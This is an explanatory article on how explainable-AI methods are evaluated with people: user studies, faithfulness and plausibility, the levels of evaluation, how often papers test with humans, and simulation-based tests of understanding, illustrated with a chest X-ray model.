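# Human evaluation of AI explanations: user studies, expert judgement, and their reliability and cost

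## What are people judging when they evaluate an explanation?

Human evaluation of AI explanations means giving people an account of why an AI model produced some output, then recording what they think of the account, learn from it or do with it. The accounts come from explainable AI (XAI), a field that *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) traces back to at least the 1980s. The field has become more urgent as AI has spread into healthcare and criminal justice.

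Most current models are neural networks, which use millions of learned numbers to turn an input into an output. Nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers, so explainable AI (XAI) researchers build methods that produce something easier to read, such as a heatmap, a rule, an example or a sentence. "Explanation" here means any output offered to a person as an account of why a model behaves as it does. A user study is an experiment or survey in which people receive explanations and researchers record their answers, decisions or opinions.

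### One X-ray, four explanations

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The model gives one X-ray a score of 0.9, high enough to flag it. A radiologist who wants to know why could get several quite different answers.

One is a heatmap, the usual way to display a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output. A simple version computes how much the output would change if each pixel were changed slightly. On this film, the brightest patch lies over a chest drain, a thin plastic tube that doctors insert in the patient's side to let the trapped air out.

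The software could also retrieve past cases, choosing the training films whose internal representations in the model are closest to this film's. If it retrieves three, all labelled "collapsed lung", the radiologist has to work out for herself what they have in common.

A counterfactual answers the question "what would have changed the result?" with an altered film. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, made such films with a second network, an autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ compresses a film $x$ into a list of numbers $z = E(x)$, and its decoder $D$ turns such a list back into a film. They then shift $z$ in the direction that changes the classifier's score $f$ fastest, and decode the result:

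$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

Positive values of $\lambda$ exaggerate whatever raises the score and negative values remove it, so the images from a series of values form a short animation. Making the changes through the decoder keeps the result looking like an X-ray, but limits the animation to what the decoder can generate. Changing the pixels directly could also change the prediction, but through specks that no one can see. In the example X-ray, the tube fades as the score falls.

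Finally, the radiologist could get a written reason, such as "thin pleural line at the right apex, no lung markings beyond it", which is a textbook sign of a collapsed lung. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, trained a model on radiologists' reports to write sentences like this.

The systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* found that clinicians mostly want explanations of individual outputs, and particularly want to know which features mattered, how certain the output is, and which past cases resemble the present one.

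The usual explanations for language models are the reasoning a model writes before its answer and labelled internal features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity with short descriptions. Researchers find these patterns with tools like sparse autoencoders. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, counts sparse autoencoders among the many XAI techniques whose output rarely influences real work.

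### Why explanations are needed, and why they are hard to mark

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person or present it "in understandable terms". On this definition, interpretability depends on the audience, so a model that is clear to its engineers may be opaque to a nurse.

They do not think every system needs explaining. Some errors have no serious consequences, and some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, have been studied and validated for so long that people trust them without an explanation. They think the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, when the formal statement of the problem leaves out some of what people want from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers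 can quantify the error and reason about it, whereas leaving a goal out of the problem statement produces a bias that nobody has measured.

They give five situations where this happens. A scientist wants knowledge, but no one can define in advance what will count. A safety engineer cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair model, but its idea of fairness is too abstract to encode in full. A clinical system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, such as cholesterol control, without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. And two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that no one has fully worked out. In each case, an explanation is one way to show the effects of the gap.

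The X-ray model has a gap of this kind. Its developers trained it to reproduce the labels in an archive, and the training objective does not distinguish treated patients from untreated ones. A chest drain predicts the label "collapsed lung" very well but is useless for finding a collapsed lung that everyone has missed.

Real models seem to have learned this shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased film above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing). Its classifier reached 0.81 on a mixed test set, 0.85 when every diseased film had a drain and 0.77 when none did. The earlier study it set out to check had found 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. The gap is indirect evidence, since patients with drains may also have larger and more obvious collapses.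 It also varies a good deal between models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found only 0.840 against 0.812 for a model trained on both images and medical text, though the model's later layers still showed signs of the shortcut. The drain labels in that study were also unreliable, as three of the five films inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

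So the hospital needs to see a heatmap that highlights the drain, but it also needs to know whether the heatmap is right. Further scans or the patient's later course can settle whether the diagnosis was correct, but there is usually no such check for the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators have no ground truth for what the correct explanation should be.

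One substitute is to have experts outline the diseased region and measure how far the heatmap overlaps with it. Cohen and colleagues did this and found an average overlap for pneumothorax of between 0.01 and 0.03, on a scale that runs to 1, for a classifier with a respectable AUC of 0.78. They could not tell whether the model was using irrelevant features or the outlines were wrong. Even perfect outlines would not have shown what the model used, because they record only where the disease is.

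### Faithfulness, plausibility, understanding and decisions

With no answer key, researchers measure other things, and these come apart more easily than the everyday phrase "a good explanation" suggests.

Faithfulness (some papers say correctness or fidelity) is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce similar explanations, but nothing in its training guarantees that they are connected to the computation behind the output. The written reasons in Kayser and colleagues' study came from training of this kind, so the sentence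 about the pleural line could appear under the example film even if the model's score came almost entirely from the drain.

Heatmaps can have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues repeated a known check, replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the heatmap changed. With one popular method, guided backpropagation, the heatmap stayed very similar even after they had randomised a large part of the network, so it can't give people much information about the model.

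No one can observe faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests of it as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

The drain heatmap is the opposite, faithful but implausible. A radiologist would probably rate it poorly, because a tube is a bad reason to diagnose a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). But the flaw is in the model, and the heatmap is useful because it exposes that flaw. Studies can easily blur the difference between judging the model and judging the explanation. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them wrong, and asked about each: "Is the model looking at the correct feature?" One radiologist came away sure that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube", which is a valuable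 finding. Still, radiologists answering that question are judging the model if the explanation is faithful, and it is unclear what they are judging if it isn't.

Baer and colleagues distinguish the correctness of an explanation from understanding, which is a state of the user. The radiologist understands the X-ray model, at least in part, if she can anticipate what it will do, such as that it is likely to miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain. A faithful heatmap may not be enough for her to do this, because she may think the bright patch marks the edge of the lung beside the tube and still believe that the model works much as she does. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI's outputs, and only some of those who saw fully correct explanations did well above chance.

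Evaluating decision quality means checking whether people do their own jobs better with the model's help. A radiologist could fully understand that a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, yet gain nothing on X-rays where she would have spotted the collapse unaided. A trainee could improve without understanding the model at all, by following its answers when they are usually right.

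Kayser and colleagues found that people can prefer explanations that make them more likely to accept wrong advice. They gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was correct 70% of the time. The advice came with a heatmap, a written reason, both or neither. Participants believed they were working with four different models, but all four versions used the same classifier. They ranked the version with written reasons highest and the one with heatmaps lowest, and they judged the heatmap version to be 17% less accurate than the written one. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2% less accurate with written reasons alone than with heatmaps, because they accepted the error more often.

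In the same study, three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained, another property that is easy to mistake for faithfulness. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its written explanation scored relatively high on this measure, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when it gave no explanation.

In medicine, explanations have a mixed effect on decisions. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

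### What people favour in an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, gives little support to the idea that people find explanations convincing roughly in proportion to their accuracy. Plausibility therefore matters as a separate target of evaluation. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and want an answer that fits the contrast. They don't expect a complete list of causes, and select one or two, with a bias towards causes that are unusual, recent or intentional. They also fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. When they judge explanations, they favour ones that are simple, cover many events and agree with their prior beliefs.

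In one experiment in Miller's review, participants preferred to explain a woman's weight gain, fatigue and nausea by a single cause, pregnancy, rather than by three separate ones (she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus). They may have done so because three independent misfortunes at once are improbable. To test this, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo used a similar set-up but gave participants frequencies that made the separate causes jointly more likely than the single one. The preference for the single cause weakened but persisted unless the combination was much more likely.

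People don't always want the most certain cause as an explanation. Oxygen in the atmosphere certainly contributed to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, while faulty seals only probably did. People reasonably prefer the seals as an explanation because oxygen was also present at every successful launch.

Miller's advice is for designers, who he thinks rely too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In a user study, the preferences he describes are a source of error. "Pleural line at the right apex" gives the radiologist a single familiar cause that agrees with her training. An accurate explanation might be that the tube contributed most, but that the patient's position, the type of scanner and many faint textures also contributed. She would probably rate that explanation lower. It is hard to tell from Miller's review how much lower, since most of the experiments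 used short stories about everyday events rather than the outputs of AI models.

### The case for testing on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as presenting something in terms that a human can understand, and the argument for human tests follows fairly directly. Whether a method meets that definition is a fact about humans, so it has to be tested on them. Software can measure how short an explanation is, or how much the model's output changes when the highlighted pixels are deleted, but those numbers are worth having only if people do better with explanations that score well. The hospital wants fewer missed collapsed lungs, for example, and no computed property of a heatmap can establish that it will get them. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sort evaluations by how closely they resemble real users doing real work, argue that success on the real task is strong evidence because it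 directly tests what the system is for. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, arguing that XAI exists to satisfy the wishes of society, so its value has to be shown in its effects on people.

Kenny and colleagues and *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) both report that the field regards tests on people as the gold standard, though neither endorses the label without reservations. A radiologist judging an explanation sees the film and the explanation but not the model's computation, so her approval cannot show that the explanation matches the computation. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies and found that most of the studies had basic weaknesses, such as poor reproducibility or the lack of a baseline or a placebo explanation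 (a display with no real information about the model) for comparison. Human studies also take a lot of time and money, which Baer and colleagues cite as one reason XAI researchers run comparatively few of them.

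## What standards of rigour have been proposed, and how often are they met?

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, researchers in 2017 typically judged interpretability in one of two ways. Some put a system to use and, if it was useful, concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as a short list of rules, was interpretable and then looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". That idea is reasonable insofar as people are the right judges of what people understand, but it can't be used to determine whether a model that uses few features is clearer than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, or whether a nurse and a scientist need the same explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation and a rule for choosing between them.

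### Three levels of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task. For the chest X-ray model, radiologists would diagnose real films with and without the heatmap, and the researchers would count the collapsed lungs the radiologists missed. This level suits researchers with a particular application in mind. They can ask the experts to do only part of the task to shorten the experiment and make more experts willing to take part.

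Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people using a simplified task. Participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts such as radiologists. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people follow best when they have very little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs. Participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, whether or not that output is correct (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. An existing example comes from topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Researchers corrupt part of the model's output and ask people to spot the corruption, which is hard without some grasp of what the model had found.

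Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score, such as the number of features an explanation mentions or the depth of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions). This is appropriate mainly when earlier tests on people have validated the type of model or the score. For example, if experiments have shown that people can follow shallow decision trees, a later paper can present a more accurate tree of the same depth without a new user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept computed scores alone when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

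"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper claiming that its heatmaps help radiologists needs to test radiologists, or at least people doing a closely related task, while computed scores can be enough for a paper that offers a faster way to find short rule lists. This rule doesn't require a user study in every paper, but it makes a bare claim that a model is "interpretable" hard to defend. The paper also recommends that researchers state what the formal problem leaves out, the level of the evaluation, and the features of the task and the method that matter.

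For application-grounded tests they also want a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations produced by other people help. In the hospital, this could be a note from a colleague. Testing a heatmap against no explanation shows whether it helps at all, while testing it against the colleague's note shows how much help was available. Some researchers have included such a condition. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of reviews with four types of explanation, one of which came from experts.

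### The matrix of tasks and methods

Even a well-run experiment of this kind covers one method on one task. To generalise from such experiments, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

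With enough cells filled, standard machine-learning techniques could look for a pattern. Matrix factorisation, which recommendation systems use to guess which films a viewer will like, approximates each cell by combining two short lists of numbers:

$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is people's performance on task $i$ with method $j$, $u_i$ describes the task and $v_j$ describes the method. Researchers would use the fitted values to predict which methods are promising for a new task. The values might also reveal what makes tasks alike. For example, preventing errors at a hospital bedside might resemble moderating social media posts, since both involve quick decisions about single cases.

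Each cell pairs a task with a method and requires an application-grounded experiment with suitable experts, so ten tasks and ten methods would take a hundred experiments. Someone would also have to build a repository of realistic cases and find specialists willing to keep evaluating new methods on them. The fitted numbers are also unlabelled, so researchers would have to guess what each one represents and run further experiments to check.

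Doshi-Velez and Kim listed hypotheses that cheaper human-grounded experiments could test. Tasks might differ in whether the user wants to understand the whole model or a single decision, in what the problem statement leaves out, in the time available and in the user's expertise. Methods might differ in the basic units of their explanations ("cognitive chunks"), in how many units there are and in how they fit together.

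Both of them worked on one such test, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It used hand-written sets of if-then rules that varied in length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms repeated. The rules recommended either recipes or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted recommendations, checked suggested ones, and said whether a change in the input would affect whether a recommendation was right. New concepts affected their performance more than repeated terms did, and the trends were similar for both subjects and all three tasks. This gives some support to the idea that some principles carry over between tasks. But all the explanations were rule sets, so the experiment doesn't show how rules compare with heatmaps, and the columns of the matrix would have to capture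 differences of that sort.

No one seems to have built the matrix. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz and colleagues still listed "what the 'Imagenet' of XAI would be" among the open problems. Imagenet is the image collection that computer-vision researchers long used to measure their progress.

The dataset in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest in size, with about 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 20 explanation methods, four image collections and seven underlying networks. But the ratings only record opinions. One of the six questions, for example, measured plausibility by asking whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class. The annotators generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts, but they were not given a task that would show whether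 either improved their performance.

Suitable datasets are also scarce. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) examined 53 language datasets used to study explanations. They checked whether each had a real application, had realistic inputs and was hard enough for people to want help. Only 17 met all three criteria. One popular dataset failed because it contains questions people can answer without a model's help, such as what a waiter will do at the end of a meal. The researchers recommended four of the 17, the only ones that also carried more than a low risk and had no quality problems.

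Rows of the matrix can also go out of date. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues add that a model should be good enough to be worth consulting but not good enough to work alone. On one of the four datasets, which involves checking claims about contracts, a newer model beat the previous best score by 24.5 points, and working with a model began to make sense. On another, about medical evidence, models were still too weak. AI has improved so much since 2024 that models may now be able to do some of these tasks alone. A matrix that took ten years to fill would therefore mix results from very different models.

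In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang, Doshi-Velez and colleagues surveyed XAI experts and crowd workers about which criteria for explanations, such as faithfulness and compactness, matter for which broad uses, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. An engineer looking for a bug may insist on faithfulness, while a lay person may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. The results are opinions about what a good explanation needs, so they can help researchers decide what to measure, but they don't show which explanation methods do well.

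### What later standards add

The three levels specify who should take part and how realistic the task should be, but not what to measure. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesised that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model (their own understanding of how the AI works), which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If so, a study that measures only the first step or only the last can't show where an explanation failed. Their framework has separate measures for the quality of explanations, users' satisfaction, their mental models, their curiosity, their trust and reliance, and how well the person and the AI perform together.

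The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), says that chain of steps is deficient as a psychological model but keeps the measures. Its most practical part is a list of ways to find out what a user believes about a system, with the drawbacks of each. For example, users can think aloud while they work, which gives rich information but takes a long time to analyse. They can also predict what the AI will do, which is quick but depends on a careful choice of cases. The framework also includes a checklist for judging whether an explanation is good, intended for researchers who did not build the system.

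In spring 2025, AI and human-computer interaction researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to write reusable study designs. One speaker had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI systems. No study could measure them all, so in the seminar report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly build on work by Liao and colleagues and choose criteria according to how the explanations will be used. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs faithful explanations that cover many cases. How well the person performs alongside the AI doesn't matter for auditing, but it is central for decision support.

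The seminar also put the tests in order, with faithfulness checks before any user study. This is compatible with Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that people validate a computed score first, because a score such as an explanation's length is a stand-in for human understanding and so needs evidence from people. A faithfulness score measures how well the explanation matches the model. People can't validate that score by looking at the explanation, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

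The most complete of the seminar's three designs is for intensive care. One bed is free, and nurses must choose which of ten patients gets it. They first choose alone, then see an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees counterfactuals, and a third sees which features made the AI rank one patient above another. The AI is right in 80% of cases. The researchers analyse its correct and incorrect advice separately, because an explanation that only makes nurses follow the AI more often would help when the advice is correct and do harm when it is wrong.

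In a second design, experts see explanations while correcting a tumour classifier's mistakes on 20 images, about three of which it gets wrong. The researchers then retrain the model and check whether it improves. Other experts make corrections without explanations, since an improvement alone would not show that the explanations had helped. The third design tests whether people can judge the fairness of a hiring system. Online participants could stand in for job applicants, but less easily for hiring managers.

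The group outlined these designs without specifying how many decisions each nurse would make or how many nurses a study would need. None includes the human-produced explanations that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted as a baseline.

Moshkovitz and colleagues aimed their checklist at individual papers and at the people who review them. A paper should:

1. define precisely what its explanations are meant to achieve, and for whom;
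2. make claims that some experiment could refute;
3. test faithfulness, and not treat a convincing picture as proof;
4. describe a concrete use, where "helps trust" is too vague;
5. test the method with people in its intended setting.

They think earlier work has met each point, though perhaps no single paper has met all five. If the fifth is impossible, they accept a computed score that researchers have validated against people's performance on the same task. This is narrower than the 2017 condition, so evidence that people follow short rules in general would not justify using rule length as the score for loan officers.

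They also disagree with Hoffman and colleagues about satisfaction. They want tests on people to measure whether an explanation improves performance, not whether users find it plausible, satisfying or faithful. The X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues supports this view, since participants accepted more wrong advice with the explanations they liked best than with those they liked least. Satisfaction may still be worth recording because people might stop using a tool they dislike, but it is poor evidence that the tool works.

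### How often researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, with a librarian's help for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer yes/no questions about papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and separately surveyed people who use explainable AI. The shares they found differ widely.

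| Source | What they counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI keywords | 0.7% (128 papers) |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of those papers, with terms for human testing in the title or abstract | 54% (the same 128) |
| *Position* | 617 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | 11% |
| *Position* | Smaller samples from a vision and a language conference in 2025 | 19% and 20% |
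| *Position* | 34 researchers and practitioners, each describing a recent project | 11.8% (4 people) |

The 0.7% figure surprised the researchers, who had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work. But it is a minimum, because their search could miss papers with user studies. They read only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" next to one like "test", "feedback" or "interview". The words "study" and "participants" were not on the list, so the search could easily have missed a paper with "a user study with 40 participants" in its abstract. The review by Pičulin and colleagues covered 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as this search found.

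Suh and colleagues fairly point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also write that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that don't mention humans test their explanations on people, but their data can't support this because they didn't read those papers. The search that produced the 18,254 papers included any that mentioned "transparent AI" or similar phrases, and some of those probably offer no new explanation to test.

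Suh and colleagues' 54% has the opposite bias, because it comes from papers that had already mentioned something like human testing. Even so, 109 of these papers ran no test on people. Some said their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with human labels, which Suh and colleagues did not count. The other 128 papers met a low bar, since any actual experiment on the method counted, including ones that asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

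The 11% is a better guide to machine-learning research, because the language model was not limited to a few phrases in the abstract. However, the model's accuracy on this question is uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, but the 25 were spread over 20 different questions, so perhaps one or two were about user studies. The share was between 9% and 11% at every conference they covered, which suggests that it isn't a fluke of one year, but the model could also have produced this pattern by consistently misreading papers. They left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five evaluated with users. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a reasonable estimate for papers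 at the main AI conferences.

Of the same 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, about five times as many as claimed to run a user study. The language model recorded only what papers claimed, so neither figure measures the quality of the tests. But the imbalance fits the observation in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) that computed scores still dominate the field.

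In the survey, four of the 34 people said they had used a user study to check the *correctness* of explanations in one recent project. Others may have run user studies in other projects or for other purposes. A user study is an odd way to check correctness, since participants can't see what the model computed. The more worrying results are that almost a quarter had not checked correctness at all, and that 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

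None of these counts measures how often researchers follow the 2017 rule, because nobody compared each paper's evaluation with its claim. A low share of user studies would be acceptable if most papers claimed only a better algorithm or a finding about the model.

### Does research on model internals need user studies?

Some researchers say they aim to learn how neural networks work, not to help a user. This aim is common in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the computations inside a network. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their main criticism, which they direct at methods presented as useful to someone. Suh and colleagues similarly concede that if researchers set out a principle they have discovered, experts in the field can check it directly, and a broader test of whether people find it interpretable is probably unnecessary.

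The exemption follows from matching the evaluation to the claim. A claim that a certain circuit in a network does addition is about the network, so the way to test it is to interfere with the circuit and see whether the network can still add. Asking lay people whether they find the explanation clear would not show whether the claim is true.

Suh and colleagues suspect that such papers are a small minority, but they may not be at machine-learning conferences, since 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Still, the exemption can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if none of the mechanistic papers included or needed a user study, leaving them out would raise the share with user studies only from 11% to about 13%. Leaving out the concept-based papers as well, on the same assumption,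 would raise it to about 21%.

The exemption also stops applying when researchers offer their findings for practical use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* values an explanation by how much it improves a decision, and applies this to mechanistic interpretability used to identify threats in a model's behaviour. If a company uses labelled internal features to decide whether a model is safe to release, the people reading the labels are users, and a study can test whether they make better decisions with the labels than without.

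## How can a test show that someone understands a model?

The usual way to test whether the radiologist understands the X-ray model is to have her predict its outputs. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and separated tests like this from questionnaires about how well people feel they understand a model. Explanations tended to make people feel they understood better, but had mixed effects on how well they did on the tests.

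### The tasks

In a forced choice, participants see two explanations of the same output and pick the one they prefer. If 70 people out of 100 prefer one heatmap to another, the preference is probably real, since random choices would give about 50. But the task doesn't check their choices against what the model does, so participants could answer every question without learning anything about the model, and an invented explanation could win.

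Forward simulation does depend on the model, because the researcher marks the participant's predictions against what the model really produced, right or wrong.

Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the participant already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking the participant what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had the researcher make the change and the participant predict the new output. For example, the radiologist could see a film with a drain, its score of 0.9 and the heatmap, and then say whether the model would still flag the film with the drain edited out. This version is easier to run with many people because participants don't have to come up with the change themselves.

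In the intruder test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009, participants look for a word that researchers have added to one of a topic model's themes. For example, they might see "lung, chest, cough, breath, oxygen, mortgage" and have to pick out "mortgage". Guessing succeeds one time in six, and people do little better than that when the theme is incoherent. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as a form of forward simulation, because the participant has to tell the model's real output from a corrupted one. But it seems closer to a test of whether the theme makes sense to a reader. Someone could find every intruder and still not know which themes the model would assign to a new document.

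### Measuring what the explanation adds

People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so the quantity of interest is the difference that the explanation makes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose a participant predicts whether the X-ray model will flag each of 40 films, and the model flags half of them. Tossing a coin would match the model on about 20 films. She matches it on 24 (60%) without explanations and on 30 (75%) with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 75% would overstate how much the explanations helped, because she scored 60% without them.

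A gain of 15 points is also harder to achieve from a starting point of 80% than from 60%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Here that is 0.15 / 0.40, or about 0.38. The explanations removed 38% of her errors.

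Even a large gain can be spurious. Take a participant who ignores the model and simply diagnoses each film herself. The model is right on 90% of films and she is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will match the model whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Now a heatmap helps her find the edge of the lung, and her own diagnoses become perfect. She matches the model on 90% of films, a gain of 16 points, but she has learned nothing about how the model works.

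Hase and Bansal remedied this by balancing the test items, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. The model is then right on half of the films, and the participant who diagnoses for herself scores 50% both before and after seeing the heatmap. But a balanced test contains many more errors than users would normally meet, so it is a poor measure of how well people anticipate the model's everyday behaviour.

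*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which trains language models to write more informative reasoning, deals with easy guesses in another way. It uses cases where the model behaves differently from what the predictor, also a language model, would expect. Reasoning counts as actively helpful only if the predictor correctly predicts the model's behaviour with it and fails when given only the model's original answer.

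An explanation can also reveal the model's output. LIME, a popular feature attribution method, displays the model's predicted probability next to the feature scores, so participants who see a LIME explanation of a test item can read off the output. A written reason that ends "so the lung has collapsed" also states the output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing.

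A training phase avoids this problem. Participants study some cases with outputs and explanations, then take a test on new cases with both hidden. Because they also learn from the training cases themselves, they have to be compared with people who saw the same cases without explanations. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on screen because it is for the original input and the question is about an edited one.

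Participants also need to answer every item. If they can skip the ones they are unsure about, an explanation that is clear but covers only a few cases will look better than it is.

### Hase and Bansal's test of five methods

Hase and Bansal combined these controls in what they describe as the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

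In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them.

The researchers tested five methods. LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that nearly guarantees the output. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The composite method combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

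| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance, so even these two could plausibly be due to chance. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain of five points. It is better evidence that none of the methods had a large, general effect than that most of them had no effect.

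One test item shows why an explanation can fail. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that output. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied. Participants then needed to know whether "bittersweet" was necessary for the positive rating, which the rule did not cover. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

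Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not detectably predict who got the counterfactual items right. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was estimated to change accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### When people can see how the model works

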